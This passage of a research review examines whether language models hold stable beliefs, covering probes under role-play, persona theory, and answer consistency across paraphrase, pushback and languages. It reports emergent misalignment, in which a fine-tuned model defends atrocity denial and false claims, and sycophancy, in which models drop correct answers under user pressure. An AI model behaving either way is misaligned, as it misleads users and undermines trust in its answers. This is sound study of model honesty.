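The researchers placed each claim in the user's message and applied the probe to the claim's last token. They retrained the probe for each fine-tuned model and scaled its scores so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. In the behavioural tests, they wrote the false claim into the model's previous reply. The user then either replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree" or asked a question whose answer depends on the claim.

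| Training | Rise in probe score for false claims | Defended when challenged | Later answer fits the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a character's answers | +0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | +0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The researchers conclude that ordinary role-play is shallow. The fine-tuned model could speak fluently as Darwin and still retract Darwin's mistakes when challenged, often without leaving the role. It defended claims 64.9% of the time when they were true today and the character accepted them. Character training went further and also made the model deny modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model did.

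The rows of the table are not strictly comparable. The persona scores come from claims that a historical figure would have believed, while the emergent misalignment score comes from claims that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible. On simple factual errors, emergent misalignment raised the score by only 0.01. The persona and misalignment scores also come from different layers. Elsewhere, the paper reports the same +0.12 persona figure as the gap between believed and rejected claims at layer 30. The misalignment score comes from layer 56, where that gap was 0.20.

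The behavioural scores for emergent misalignment also need caution, because they cover a wider set of claims than the probe score. The model defended false claims of every kind at high rates, including the simple factual errors that the probe still scored as false. Defending a claim is therefore not reliable evidence that the model's internal representation of its truth has changed. A general tendency to defend any claim can't fully explain the result, since the model defended true claims only 35% of the time.

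The amount of training doesn't explain the difference between misalignment and role-play. The researchers trained another Llama on Ada Lovelace's answers, using as many examples as the medical advice dataset had. That model defended 3.3% of the claims Lovelace would have believed, while the misaligned model defended 45.8% of its false claims.

Training is also a weaker test of whether one model represents a claim as true in one role and false in another than prompts or in-context examples, which leave the weights unchanged. Because training changes the weights, the new model may represent the claim differently from the original model but the same way in every context.

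### Falsehoods that fit the character

All four ways of inducing a character affected the probe's scores. False claims generally scored lower when the model took on a character, but the drop was smaller for claims the character would have believed than for claims it would have rejected. In the probe's raw units, the difference at layer 56 was 0.86 with a system prompt, 0.46 with 32 in-context examples, 0.93 with fine-tuning and 0.56 with character training. It was positive for every character under prompting and fine-tuning. There would be no reason to expect this pattern if role-play affected only the model's words.

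The size of the effect depends heavily on how the researchers measured it. With retrained probes and scores on a scale from 0 to 1, the difference was 0.20 for character training and close to zero for fine-tuning, the reverse of their order in the raw figures. The raw figure for fine-tuning also comes from a model that still had the character's system prompt. A prompt alone produced a difference almost as large, so the system prompt may account for most of that figure.

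A probe might also give the character's beliefs higher scores because it detects what the character would say. The researchers therefore trained a separate probe to distinguish the believed claims from the rejected ones. It was 95% accurate, and its direction had a cosine of almost exactly zero with the truth direction. But a low cosine is weak evidence that two probes respond to different things, as the comparisons between domains showed. In a more convincing check, the researchers removed the new probe's direction from the activations of the character-trained Llama, and about 61% of the difference in scores remained.

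Other controls suggest that much of the effect of in-context examples depends little on the particular person. Biographical facts about the right character produced a difference of 0.88 at layer 30, compared with 0.67 for facts taken from the other characters and 0.33 for encyclopaedia-style facts. A generally historical context may make old theories seem more plausible. The researchers also acknowledge that their probe may partly track how likely a statement is to appear in text.

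But layer 30 is a poor place to measure this. When the researchers tested the original probe on ordinary true and false statements in chat format, it did no better than chance at layers 24 to 30. At layer 56, its AUROC was 0.92. The differences measured at layer 56 are therefore stronger evidence than these controls.

### Gemini's borrowed identity

A role may also change what a model believes about itself, as seems to have happened when Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen. Their prompts were ordinary descriptions of an assistant and its developer. Gemini went back to identifying as Gemini only after long questioning with convincing evidence, or after contrived prompts like those used to bypass a model's safety training. It did not adopt the roles of political figures or obviously fictional characters in the same way. When the prompt told Gemini to "pretend", it dropped the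 role after one message saying that it could stop.

The effect was weaker in one direction, as the researchers could not easily persuade Gemini that it was Qwen when the system prompt gave no identity. Plausibility seems to matter, since most of the models they asked judged the Qwen prompts believable as real system prompts and the fictional jobs in MASK much less believable.

Gemini might only have been obeying its instructions. Smith and colleagues think this is unlikely, because obedience should also have kept it in character when the prompt said "pretend". But an obedient model that still represented itself as Gemini could treat the two instructions differently, because "pretend" sets up a game that the user can end and "You are Qwen" does not. The experiment relied on Gemini's answers and did not use a probe, so it can't show whether Gemini still represented itself as Gemini while answering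 as Qwen.

They argue more broadly that researchers who test for lies typically assume a model's beliefs stay the same when the context changes. The researchers find out what a model believes in one context, change the context, and count a contradictory answer as deception. But if the new prompt changed the belief, the answer was honest.

Asking the same question in different words would normally help establish what a model believes. But a model maintaining a lie can give consistent false answers, so researchers have to rely on what it said in other contexts, which requires the original assumption again. An animal's actions provide independent evidence of its beliefs. If a dog wants food and goes to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food there. A chat model's goals are much less clear, and most of its actions are more statements. Smith and colleagues suggest that agents, which can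 act on their beliefs, may be easier to study.

### How truth could become a property of the speaker

Training text contains many unlabelled falsehoods, so it isn't obvious why a language model would represent truth at all. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models learn to recognise kinds of speaker. A health agency and a reputable newspaper write about different things, but both tend to be formal and accurate. A model that groups them together can use this grouping to predict what either will write on a new subject. Under this persona hypothesis, models develop a truth signal because reliable speakers have features in common.

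Joshi and colleagues tested the idea on Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. A probe that read only a question from TruthfulQA predicted somewhat better than chance whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. They infer that the model picks up a truthful or untruthful persona from the question. The probe could instead be detecting the question's difficulty, although it still beat chance within five of the six largest categories.

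They then fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to some of the questions and tested it on unrelated ones. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on false answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia lowered it to 24%, so practice at answering questions doesn't explain the improvement. But the correct response to many TruthfulQA questions is "no", so a model could improve by learning to give that answer more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, while false training lowered it to 31%.

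In a small, more controlled experiment, researchers trained models from scratch on arithmetic equations attributed to named speakers. Each operator had a true and a false meaning. For example, applying one operator to 3 and 2 might give 5 under the true meaning and 1 under the false one. In one version, two speakers were usually right about every operator and two were usually wrong. In the other, each speaker was right about different operators. Probes better predicted whether the model would answer truthfully on new operators in the first version, where a speaker's reliability carried over between operators, than in the second.

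Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, show that a truth direction can arise without names or differences in style. They assume only that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. Their evidence from news articles is indirect. Two events in the same article were both labelled "certainly false" about twice as often as chance would predict, but that label marks events that an article presents as not having happened, which an accurate article can also do.

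They trained small models on strings such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". In a true string, both capitals are correct. In a false one, both are random. Once the model has read the first pair, it can therefore tell whether to trust its memory when predicting the second capital. If a share ρ of the strings are true and there are many possible capitals, this knowledge saves an average of

H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

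bits on the last prediction. The saving is 1 bit when half the strings are true, and about 0.08 bits when 99% are. Even with the smaller incentive, the model learned a truth direction, though slowly. It memorised the pairs within about 1,000 batches of training, but true and false strings became linearly separable only after about 7,500.

In a simplified version of the model, each word adds and subtracts components of the activation. Leaving out the different weights on these components, the pattern is:

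from "France": −[France] + [Paris]

from "Paris": +[France] − [Paris]

The four terms cancel. If the second word is "Rome", it contributes +[Italy] − [Rome], and the total is −[France] + [Paris] + [Italy] − [Rome]. When each component has length 1 and is at right angles to the others, the squared length of this total is 4.

The model then rescales the activation to a fixed length. A false pair leaves a remainder that takes up much of this length, so the prediction for the next country's capital is smaller and less confident than after a true pair, which leaves no remainder. This rescaling also makes true and false strings linearly separable.

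In this small model, the truth signal measures whether a claim agrees with the model's memory, and the model uses it to predict how reliable the rest of the text will be. A false string makes the model less confident in the memorised capital, but the capital is still stored in its weights. This shows how one store of facts can produce different outputs in different contexts.

The experiment does not explain why truth directions transfer between topics, since the strings contain only one kind of fact. Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the training with natural sentences, but again used one kind of fact at a time. They found related behaviour in Llama 3 8B, where two false sentences before a factual statement made the correct answer about 4.5 times less likely than two true sentences did. Steering towards truth tended to make the correct answer more likely again.

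### Characters and their author

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, apply the idea of learned speakers to chat models. They propose that a model learns to simulate many characters during pre-training, when it learns to predict text, and that post-training then selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. They are more comfortable attributing beliefs to the Assistant than to the underlying network, much as a reader attributes beliefs to a character in a novel.

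They give the example of a character who says that water boils at 50°C. The character's author may have made the character wrong on purpose, or may be mistaken too. Similarly, a truth probe could detect what the network can work out or what the current character accepts. Training the probe only on cases where the two agree can't determine which one it detects, as in Jayabahu's game with allies and rivals. This also makes it less clear whether a method for eliciting latent knowledge should target the network or the character.

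The persona selection model offers an explanation of emergent misalignment. Someone who gives bad medical advice is more likely to be malicious or sarcastic than a helpful assistant is, so training on such advice changes the kind of character the Assistant appears to be. But this doesn't by itself explain why the misaligned Llama's truth scores rose so much more than those of a Llama fine-tuned to speak as Darwin, because both changes involve a new persona.

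One possible explanation is that a model prompted to be Darwin is still the Assistant playing him, so the Assistant's own verdicts don't change, while training on bad advice changes the Assistant itself. The role-play researchers similarly think that fine-tuning on a character's answers points the model to a character it already contains, while emergent misalignment alters the model's worldview. If the Assistant's presence keeps the truth scores stable, a base model continuing Darwin's writing should show larger shifts than a chat model pretending to be him. Neither study made this comparison, and Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a chat model's behaviour their account explains.

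### Comparing role-play with long conversations

The small effects of role-play seem hard to reconcile with the conversations about chakras and consciousness, in which a probe's scores reversed. One difference between the studies is where they applied the probe. In the role-play study, it was applied to activations at the end of a statement in the user's message, while the model was processing someone else's claim. In the conversation study, it was applied at the word "Yes" or "No" in the model's own reply. A model could represent a claim as false while reading it and still represent the false answer as the right one for its character to give.

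This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The role-play researchers also scored the statements in the model's own turn, as Slocum and colleagues had done, and report that their results did not change significantly. The difference is therefore less likely to come only from whose turn the statement appears in. The choice of token may still matter in another way, because a complete statement differs from a one-word answer at the end of a long conversation.

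The studies also measured different things, so their results can't be put on one scale, though both found movement towards what the character would accept. The margin in the conversation study shows whether false answers overtook true ones. The main role-play comparison was between two sets of false claims, so it can show that Darwin's mistakes rose relative to other false claims, but not whether the claim that aether exists overtook the claim that it doesn't.

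The content of the added text may matter more than either difference. The chakras script discussed the same subject the researchers then tested the model on, and the persuasive prompts in the experiments on implanted facts argued for the exact claims that the probe later scored as true. The historical prompts mainly described a person, and telling a model to write as Darwin gives it little evidence that aether exists.

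The reversals also look similar, in that the prompted model often gave up its implanted claims in a debate, and the scores on chakras moved much of the way back after the model criticised its own earlier replies. If arguments change the probe's readings more than roles do, some of these changes are closer to a response to evidence, which is compatible with a single belief state. But a scripted conversation about chakras is very weak evidence compared with everything the model learned in training. If such a conversation reversed the model's verdict, its beliefs would be too unstable for a reading in one conversation to be a reliable guide to the next.

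## Answers under paraphrase, framing and pushback

Asking a model the same question several times and comparing the answers is a simpler way to test whether its verdicts are stable. This needs no probe, so it also works on commercial models whose activations are private.

However, a model's answer can change without its belief changing. Models usually choose each word partly at random, so the answer can vary even when the prompt doesn't. The model may have learned so little about the subject that a slight change of wording changes its guess. It may have stored the fact but retrieve it only from some wordings. It may switch to the answer the user seems to favor while still representing its original answer as true. Finally, the model may have switched between representing the claim as true and as false. Only this last possibility counts against a single belief state, and only if the model received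 no new evidence.

Random choice alone can produce a lot of disagreement. Suppose a model dates an event to 1912 with probability 0.8 and to 1913 with probability 0.2, whatever the wording. If researchers ask in two wordings, the chance that the two answers differ is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32

The model's answers differ on 32% of paired wordings even though its belief has not changed. Researchers can measure this noise by repeating a single wording. They can also remove it with deterministic decoding, in which the model always outputs the most probable next token, but this exaggerates small shifts in probability between nearly tied answers. If a new wording lowers the probability of 1912 from 0.51 to 0.49, the answer changes.

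### Disagreement between paraphrases

Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, tested early models that fill in a missing word. They compared each model's top-ranked answers to paraphrases such as "*Homeland* premiered on ..." and "*Homeland* originally aired on ...", so random sampling could not cause differences. The most consistent model, BERT-large, gave the same answer to both sentences in 61.1% of pairs. Agreement was 65.2% for facts it got right under at least one wording and 48.1% for facts it never got right, so weak knowledge explains some of the disagreement but not most of it. A baseline that always gave the most common answer was perfectly consistent but only 23% accurate, which shows that consistency alone is not evidence of knowledge.

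Newer models still change their answers when a question is reworded. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on four sets of questions and their paraphrases, using deterministic decoding. Another model wrote the paraphrases, and human annotators agreed that 92% to 98% of a sample meant exactly the same as the original. The table shows how often a model's answers to differently worded versions of one question received conflicting grades, for obscure facts (SimpleQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), school mathematics (GSM8K) and harder mathematics (MATH-500).

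| Model | SimpleQA | TruthfulQA | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 30% | 21% | 15% | 8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 35% | 26% | 16% | 12% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 47% | 39% | 32% | 21% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 4% | 30% | 28% | 32% |

Most of the effect of rewording doesn't show up in average accuracy, because questions the model gets wrong only under one wording are offset by questions it gets wrong only under another. On TruthfulQA, Qwen3 1.7B had exactly the same accuracy whether the researchers graded its answer to each question's original wording or used its most common grade across all wordings, but the two grades differed on 23% of questions.

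The grades for factual questions were "correct", "incorrect" and "not attempted". Two different wrong dates therefore count as agreement, while a wrong date and an "I don't know" count as a conflict. This explains Llama's 4% on SimpleQA, since it declined to answer 95% of the questions in a smaller test on the same benchmark.

Faghih and colleagues attribute much of the instability to failed recall. In some cases, a model could answer a further 30% of the questions under at least one wording. But each extra wording gives the model another chance to guess correctly. A model that guessed correctly a fifth of the time would get at least one of five independent attempts right 67% of the time. The researchers also had seven models write their own paraphrases before answering. Six gave more correct answers, but several mainly became more likely to guess. Qwen3 8B's correct answers rose from 2.7%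 to 4.0%, while its wrong answers rose from 48% to 76%. The result for GPT-4.1 is better evidence of failed recall, since its correct answers rose from 39.4% to 41.8% while its wrong ones stayed at about 50%.

In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to paraphrase questions in ways that keep the meaning but cause errors. When given one paraphrase, GPT-5 wrongly answered 4.5% to 9.9% of the questions it had originally got right, depending on the dataset and the paraphrasing model. When given five paraphrases of each question, it answered at least one wrongly for 12% to 26% of those questions. The corresponding ranges for Llama-3.1-8B were 23% to 55% and 57% to 87%. These rates are higher than ordinary rewording would produce, because the paraphrasing models were trained to cause errors.

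GPT-5's errors clustered on particular questions. If it had the same 9.9% chance of failing on each paraphrase of every question, it would fail at least once in five attempts on about 41% of questions, but it did so on only 26%. The model would produce this clustering if it encodes some facts strongly and others weakly, but the similarity of the five paraphrases could also explain it.

Yu and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on their paraphrases. On one dataset, the share of questions it answered correctly under every wording rose from 6% to 17%, while the share it answered correctly under at least one wording fell from 38% to 35%. The pattern was similar but weaker on a dataset not used in training. Fine-tuning made correct answers more consistent across wordings, apparently without adding new facts, so at least some of the earlier errors probably concerned facts the model already stored.

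### Mistakes that recur

Recurring mistakes are better evidence of a single store than recurring correct answers, because separate stores would rarely contain the same mistake. If two stores each held a wrong date drawn at random from the same ten, their dates would match only a tenth of the time.

In *World Models and Consistent Mistakes in LLMs*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) looked for such recurring errors in GPT-4o. They found that its mistakes persisted when they changed the phrasing or language of the prompt, so random choice or sensitivity to particular words would not explain them. However, substantially different prompts that relied on the same information often gave inconsistent results. They conclude that GPT-4o's answers may not reflect one universal model of the world.

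This fits a model with separate local stores of information, where an error recurs only when prompts reach the same store. It could also fit a model with a single store and unreliable reasoning about what is stored there. For example, a model might consistently give the same wrong coordinates for a city, but imply a different location when asked how far it is from a neighbouring city. The second question requires a calculation, which the model could be getting wrong.

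A model can make the same mistake repeatedly without having stored it as a fact. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested people and models on everyday reasoning problems and found that changing a single word could make both more or less accurate. The models tested made very similar errors. When many models make the same mistake, a shared way of reasoning or a common source in their training text may explain it better than the beliefs of any one model.

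Consistency also does not guarantee accuracy. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), models that applied concepts more consistently than other models were also more prone to known mistakes about those concepts, after controlling for benchmark performance. Within a single model, however, consistency on a concept did not predict where the mistakes would be. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) measured whether AI agents took the same sequence of steps each time they attempted a task. On hard tasks, 52 of 61 consistent cases received a failing grade, although about 30% of those were correct answers marked wrong by the grading method.

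Across a wide range of questions, however, stable answers are more often correct. Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026), in *Is This Your Final Answer?*, measure what they call cross-contextual consistency, or C3. They leave the question unchanged and put a neutral sentence on the same topic in front of it. A sum about visitors to Buckingham Palace, for example, follows a remark that many tourists visited a castle at the weekend. They sample 30 answers with such sentences and 30 without, then compare the two sets:

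C3 = 1 − D(answers without added context, answers with added context)

Here D is a distance between the two distributions of answers, scaled from 0 to 1. Because C3 compares distributions, it largely avoids the sampling problem. The model that outputs 1912 with probability 0.8 in every context has a C3 of 1, apart from estimation error, even though its individual answers often differ. If the added sentence lowered that probability to 0.5, the model's C3 would fall.

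Wu and colleagues tested how well C3 separates correct answers from incorrect ones. The table gives AUROC values averaged over 16 models. Self-consistency is agreement among repeated answers to the same prompt.

| Questions | C3 | Self-consistency | Agreement across paraphrases | Model's stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic word problems | 0.917 | 0.861 | 0.841 | 0.532 |
| Short factual questions | 0.823 | 0.792 | 0.773 | 0.490 |
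| Common sense | 0.722 | 0.643 | 0.634 | 0.542 |
| High-school statistics | 0.597 | 0.577 | 0.547 | 0.496 |

C3's advantage over self-consistency is modest but appeared on all six benchmarks tested. This suggests that irrelevant context disturbs wrong answers more than right ones, as one would expect if many wrong answers are guesses. A firmly stored mistake would still get a high score, so C3 can't identify the kind of errors Wolfram and Schein found.

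### Challenging the model's answer

In pushback, unlike paraphrase, the user expresses a view about the model's answer. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), researchers responded to assistants' answers with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" Assistants of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, sometimes apologised for correct answers and replaced them with wrong ones. Later tests, such as those in *Firm or Fickle?* (2025), added other kinds of pressure, including rudeness, appeals to an expert or to the majority, and false agreement that introduces a wrong suggestion.

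More recent results vary widely. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that "Are you sure?" changed 4% to 11% of answers and that false counter-claims changed 15% to 34%. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 gave in sycophantically in 18% of trials. Among three small open models in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026), pushback with no content flipped 0.8% of eligible answers from Gemma-2-9B and 38.6% of those from Llama-3.1-8B. In *Narration-of-Thought* (2026), newer models scored 0% on an established sycophancy test in 22 of 24 comparisons, and the researchers concluded that the test had become too easy.

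Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, argue that a single flip rate combines several kinds of behaviour. They replayed conversations with 11 commercial models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, and repeated each one with the user's challenge deleted:

effect of pushback = flip rate with the challenge − flip rate without it

The subtraction removes changes that would have happened anyway. If the model in the earlier example answered again without using its previous reply, it would change its answer from "1912" 20% of the time without any challenge. A 25% flip rate under pushback would then mean an effect of only 5 percentage points.

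Most of the questions asked whether an action in a short story was morally wrong, so the results measure how much answers moved rather than how much accuracy was lost. Some challenges stated the opposite opinion, and others only disputed the answer. How easily opinions moved a model was almost unrelated to how easily disputes did, with an average rank correlation of −0.01. A fairly confident opinion moved GPT-5-mini by 38 points and a mild dispute moved it by 5, while Claude Haiku 4.5 moved by 13 and 22 points, respectively.

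An opposing opinion moved the models most on questions where their own answers were already divided. Huang and Zhang first sampled 21 answers to each question. When at least four of those answers differed from the majority, the opinion's effect was about 40 points larger than when all 21 agreed. For Claude Sonnet 5, the effect was 92 points on the ten most divided questions and 17.5 points on the unanimous ones. Weak commitment therefore explains much, but not all, of the movement. Opus 5 did not move on either kind of question.

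In some cases where a model appeared to give in to pushback, it was returning to its usual answer. When the replayed conversation contained an answer that the model rarely gave, an opposing opinion raised the rate of switching back to the usual answer by 33 to 77 percentage points in nine of ten models. The content of the user's message made little difference.

The wording of pushback can also affect whether a model changes its answer. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) first found that three small models repeated their original answers more than 99% of the time, so random choice could explain very little of any change under pressure. It then tested three phrasings of each kind of feedback. When the user expressed doubt, Qwen3-4B made the same decision under all three phrasings on 92% of questions. When the user suggested the correct answer, Gemma3-4B did so on only 8%. SmolLM3-3B was fully consistent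 because it always adopted the suggestion, so a model can respond consistently to pressure without having a stable view of its own.

### Predicting which answers will move

In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether unfamiliar text makes a model's judgments less stable. They asked 21 models whether true statements were true, false or neither, then inserted 100 other statements and asked again. Some of these described well-known fictional places, such as Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. Others contained invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates". None gave a reason to doubt the tested facts.

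The researchers counted a retraction when a model had accepted a true statement and then no longer did. For city locations, the median retraction rate was 51% to 53% when the added text used invented names and 17% to 27% when it was familiar fiction. For word definitions, the ranges were 49% to 67% and 29% to 34%. "Familiar" here describes the added text, not the claim being tested. Because a move from "true" to "neither" counts as a retraction, the text with invented names may also have made "neither" seem the expected answer without changing what the model represented about real cities.

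Retractions measured with probes were much rarer, at under 2% for cities and under 8% for definitions. For this test, the researchers left the activations unchanged and retrained the probe with the invented or fictional statements labelled "true". The low rates therefore show that the probe's boundary barely moved when its training labels changed, not that the models' internal representations of truth held steady while their answers changed.

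The retracted statements included rare concepts in 15 models, borderline categories (such as whether a violin is a string) in 12, and ambiguous names (such as Lima in Ohio) in 10. Retractions involving rare concepts suggest weak knowledge, but in the other cases a model may have changed its interpretation of the statement instead of its belief.

Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026), in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, tried to predict which individual claims would move. Their measure adapts a philosophical idea, that a stable belief should stay probable when one assumes anything else one doesn't reject. For a claim P that the model believes,

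stability of P = (number of claims x for which Pr(P | x) > t) / (number of all claims x)

Each x is another claim in the same domain that the model either believes or has no verdict on. Pr(P | x) is the probability of P given x, and t is the threshold for belief. If there are 200 such claims and Pr(P | x) stays above t for 176 of them, the stability of P is 176/200 = 0.88.

All these quantities come from probes rather than the models' answers. A probe first sorts statements into true, false and neither. The threshold t is the lowest probability of "true" among the statements it sorts as true. To estimate Pr(P | x), the researchers had the model read "Given x, P" and applied a second probe. In 12 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, the median stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.71 for medical indications (which drug treats what) and 0.74 for word definitions. Estimating the conditional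 probabilities differently moved the scores towards 1, so the ranking of claims is more informative than the scores.

To test the measure, the researchers paired claims that the probe rated about equally probable but that differed in stability. They asked the model to judge each claim true or false, challenged it three times, and recorded the average change in the probability of its first answer. Increases in confidence also counted as change. The probability changed more for the less stable claims in 30 of 36 combinations of model and domain. The differences were small, with medians of 0.011 to 0.026 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 11 of the 36 confidence intervals were entirely above zero.

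Low stability may be partly due to measurement error. Most of the claims x are irrelevant to P, since one city's location is little evidence of another's. Schouten and colleagues found that irrelevant text could move a probe's output nearly as much as real premises did, so a claim could lose stability because unrelated words disturbed the probe. But stability was somewhat related to the models' answers under pressure, and the probe never used those answers, so measurement error is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

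### Separating the causes

The table sets out what each cause would predict when researchers allow random sampling.

| Cause | Same wording repeated | Neutral rewording | Challenge without an argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | Answers vary | Answers vary at the same rate | No change beyond that rate |
| Weak knowledge | Answers often vary | Answers vary, with scattered errors | Large changes |
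| Failed recall | Mostly stable | Right under some wordings, wrong under others | May correct an error, given room to reason |
| Deference | Stable | Stable | Drops the answer or adopts the user's |
| Changed belief | Stable | Stable unless the wording suggests another role | Changes, and related answers change to match |

Repeating a question in the same wording isolates random choice, and sampling each question many times identifies weak commitment. Failed recall is harder to establish, because a correct answer under a new wording could be a lucky guess. Questions with answers that can be calculated help, since the model's working may be visible. When Huang and Zhang challenged answers to arithmetic problems, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another abandoned correct answers without any written work. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that the permitted reply length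 determined whether pushback made models sycophantic or led them to correct themselves. A test that allows only a one-word reply could therefore make failed recall look like deference.

Deference and a changed belief are the hardest to distinguish, because both produce the user's answer. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the user's attitude separately from the answer the user supplied. In small open models, asking again or agreeing with the model corrected almost no errors. Stating the correct answer corrected many, with or without "you are wrong", and stating a plausible wrong answer replaced many correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B made 81 trivia errors that persisted when the question was repeated once. Further repeats fixed two of them and a new conversation fixed none, but supplying the correct answer fixed 75% to 95%. These errors look like stored mistakes. The corrections could be learning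 or copying, since Qwen usually reproduced the user's words exactly.

Tran also tracked four measures of confidence through the same conversations. As the user kept talking, Qwen's stated confidence fell, while the probability it gave to the words of its answer often rose. The score from a probe trained on first answers rose when the model switched to the correct answer, but also when it kept a wrong one. The second pattern did not replicate on new questions in four of the other models. Tran concludes that the measures can't all be estimates of one underlying confidence. This conclusion is compatible with a single belief state, because some of the measures may be poor.

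The fourth measure was the probability the model gave to "true" when judging its own answer. It barely changed in most conversations, but when a user got Qwen to switch from a correct answer to a wrong one, the probability fell by an average of 0.85 on a scale from 0 to 1. Qwen rated the answer it had just adopted as almost certainly false, as one would expect if it was deferring to the user. Tran ran this check on only one model and 200 trivia questions. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) offers some support, reporting that removing a single direction from another Qwen model's activations prevented about a quarter of answer flips. The remaining flips could come from any of the other causes, including a real change of belief.

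## Answers and internal signals across languages

Translation is a more demanding version of the paraphrase test. "Sound can't travel through a vacuum" means the same in English and Korean, but the two sentences share almost no tokens, so a model can't give consistent verdicts just by recognising the wording. The prompt also contains no user opinion that could sway the answer. A model with a single belief state should give the same verdict on the claim in every language it handles well. If it also has a shared readout, a probe trained on English statements should work on Korean ones.

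### How far answers diverge

Manev (2026), in *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs*, asked four open models for facts such as people's occupations and countries' capitals in six languages. For each question, he sampled 10 answers at each of two settings for randomness. He then compared how often each answer appeared in each pair of languages, using the Jensen-Shannon distance. With only two possible answers, this is

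distance = √(H(m) − ½H(p) − ½H(q))

Here p and q are the probabilities of the first answer in the two languages, and m is their average. H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) measures in bits how uncertain the answer is. The distance is 0 if p = q and 1 if the model always gives different answers in the two languages.

Suppose a model calls a painter with dual nationality "French" 80% of the time in one language and 50% of the time in another. Then the average, m, is 0.65, and the distance is √(0.934 − 0.361 − 0.5) = 0.27.

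Manev's average distances ranged from 0.13 for Spanish and Swedish to 0.28 for Bulgarian and Korean. When grouped by type of fact, the averages ranged from 0.13 for capitals to 0.41 for occupations.

These figures overstate how much a model's factual answers conflict across languages. Many of the questions have several correct answers, so a model can call someone a painter in German and a sculptor in Korean without contradicting itself. Sampling noise also adds to the distance. Two sets of 20 answers would be about 0.1 apart on average even if the probability of a given answer were 0.8 in both languages.

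Asking models to judge statements avoids the problem of several correct answers. In *SWORD*, Park, Kang and colleagues (2026) took 500 facts from the database Wikidata and made four false versions of each by replacing the subject or the object. A model then judged each statement true or false in eight languages. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B when the false statements had a plausible replacement subject.

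| | English | German | Korean |
|---|---|---|---|
| True statements accepted | 80% | 85% | 88% |
| False statements rejected | 76% | 56% | 29% |

Llama accepted 8 percentage points more of the true statements in Korean than in English, and 47 points more of the false ones. It was more inclined to answer "true" in Korean, but that probably doesn't explain the whole difference. It also seems to have been worse at telling true statements from false ones. A test containing only true statements would have made Korean look like the model's best language.

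Qwen3-14B, by contrast, leaned towards "false", accepting only 22% of true statements in Korean compared with 58% in English. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no comparable drop in Korean or Japanese, but it had written the test sentences. Llama 3.1 doesn't officially support Korean, so its results may not apply to languages that a model has learned well.

Calvo Figueras, Sagarzazu and colleagues (2025), in *Truth Knows No Language*, had professionals translate TruthfulQA into Spanish, Catalan, Galician and Basque. The differences between languages were smaller than they had expected. On a multiple-choice version, six chat models averaged 57.7% in English and 51.7% in Basque. When the models wrote their own answers and another model graded them, the scores were further apart, at 76.5% in English and 55.1% in Basque, with the other languages in between. Models handled questions about universal facts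 better across languages than questions tied to a particular country or time.

As with paraphrases, a model can have similar average scores in two languages but answer the same questions differently. The grading can also hide differences, because TruthfulQA counts replies such as "I have no comment" as truthful. Base models often scored higher in Spanish than in English because they gave such replies more often in Spanish.

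### Comparing probes with final answers

A model may give a wrong answer in Arabic because it doesn't represent the fact when processing Arabic, or because the information is present but doesn't reach the output. In *Fair Fact-Checking*, Ahmad, Seyedin and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities by testing eight models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, on 1,500 claims in eight languages. Half of the claims were true. To measure a model's final answer, they subtracted its output score for "FALSE" from its score for "TRUE" and calculated an AUROC across claims. They also trained a linear probe on activations from an intermediate layer.

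The difference was greatest in the smallest model, Llama-3B. Its answers in Arabic had an AUROC of 0.523, close to chance, while the probe reached 0.871 on the same claims. In English, its answers reached 0.857.

Across all eight models, answers averaged 0.870 in English and 0.823 in the other languages. Ahmad and colleagues split this gap into two parts:

gap = (probe in English − probe elsewhere) + (loss elsewhere − loss in English)

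The probes' AUROC averaged 0.935 in English and 0.910 in other languages, which accounts for 0.026 of the gap between English and other languages (differences are computed before rounding). The loss, which is the probe's AUROC minus that of the model's answers, was 0.066 in English and 0.086 in other languages, which accounts for another 0.021. By this measure, a little over half the gap comes from weaker information in the activations, and the rest comes from the model using that information less effectively.

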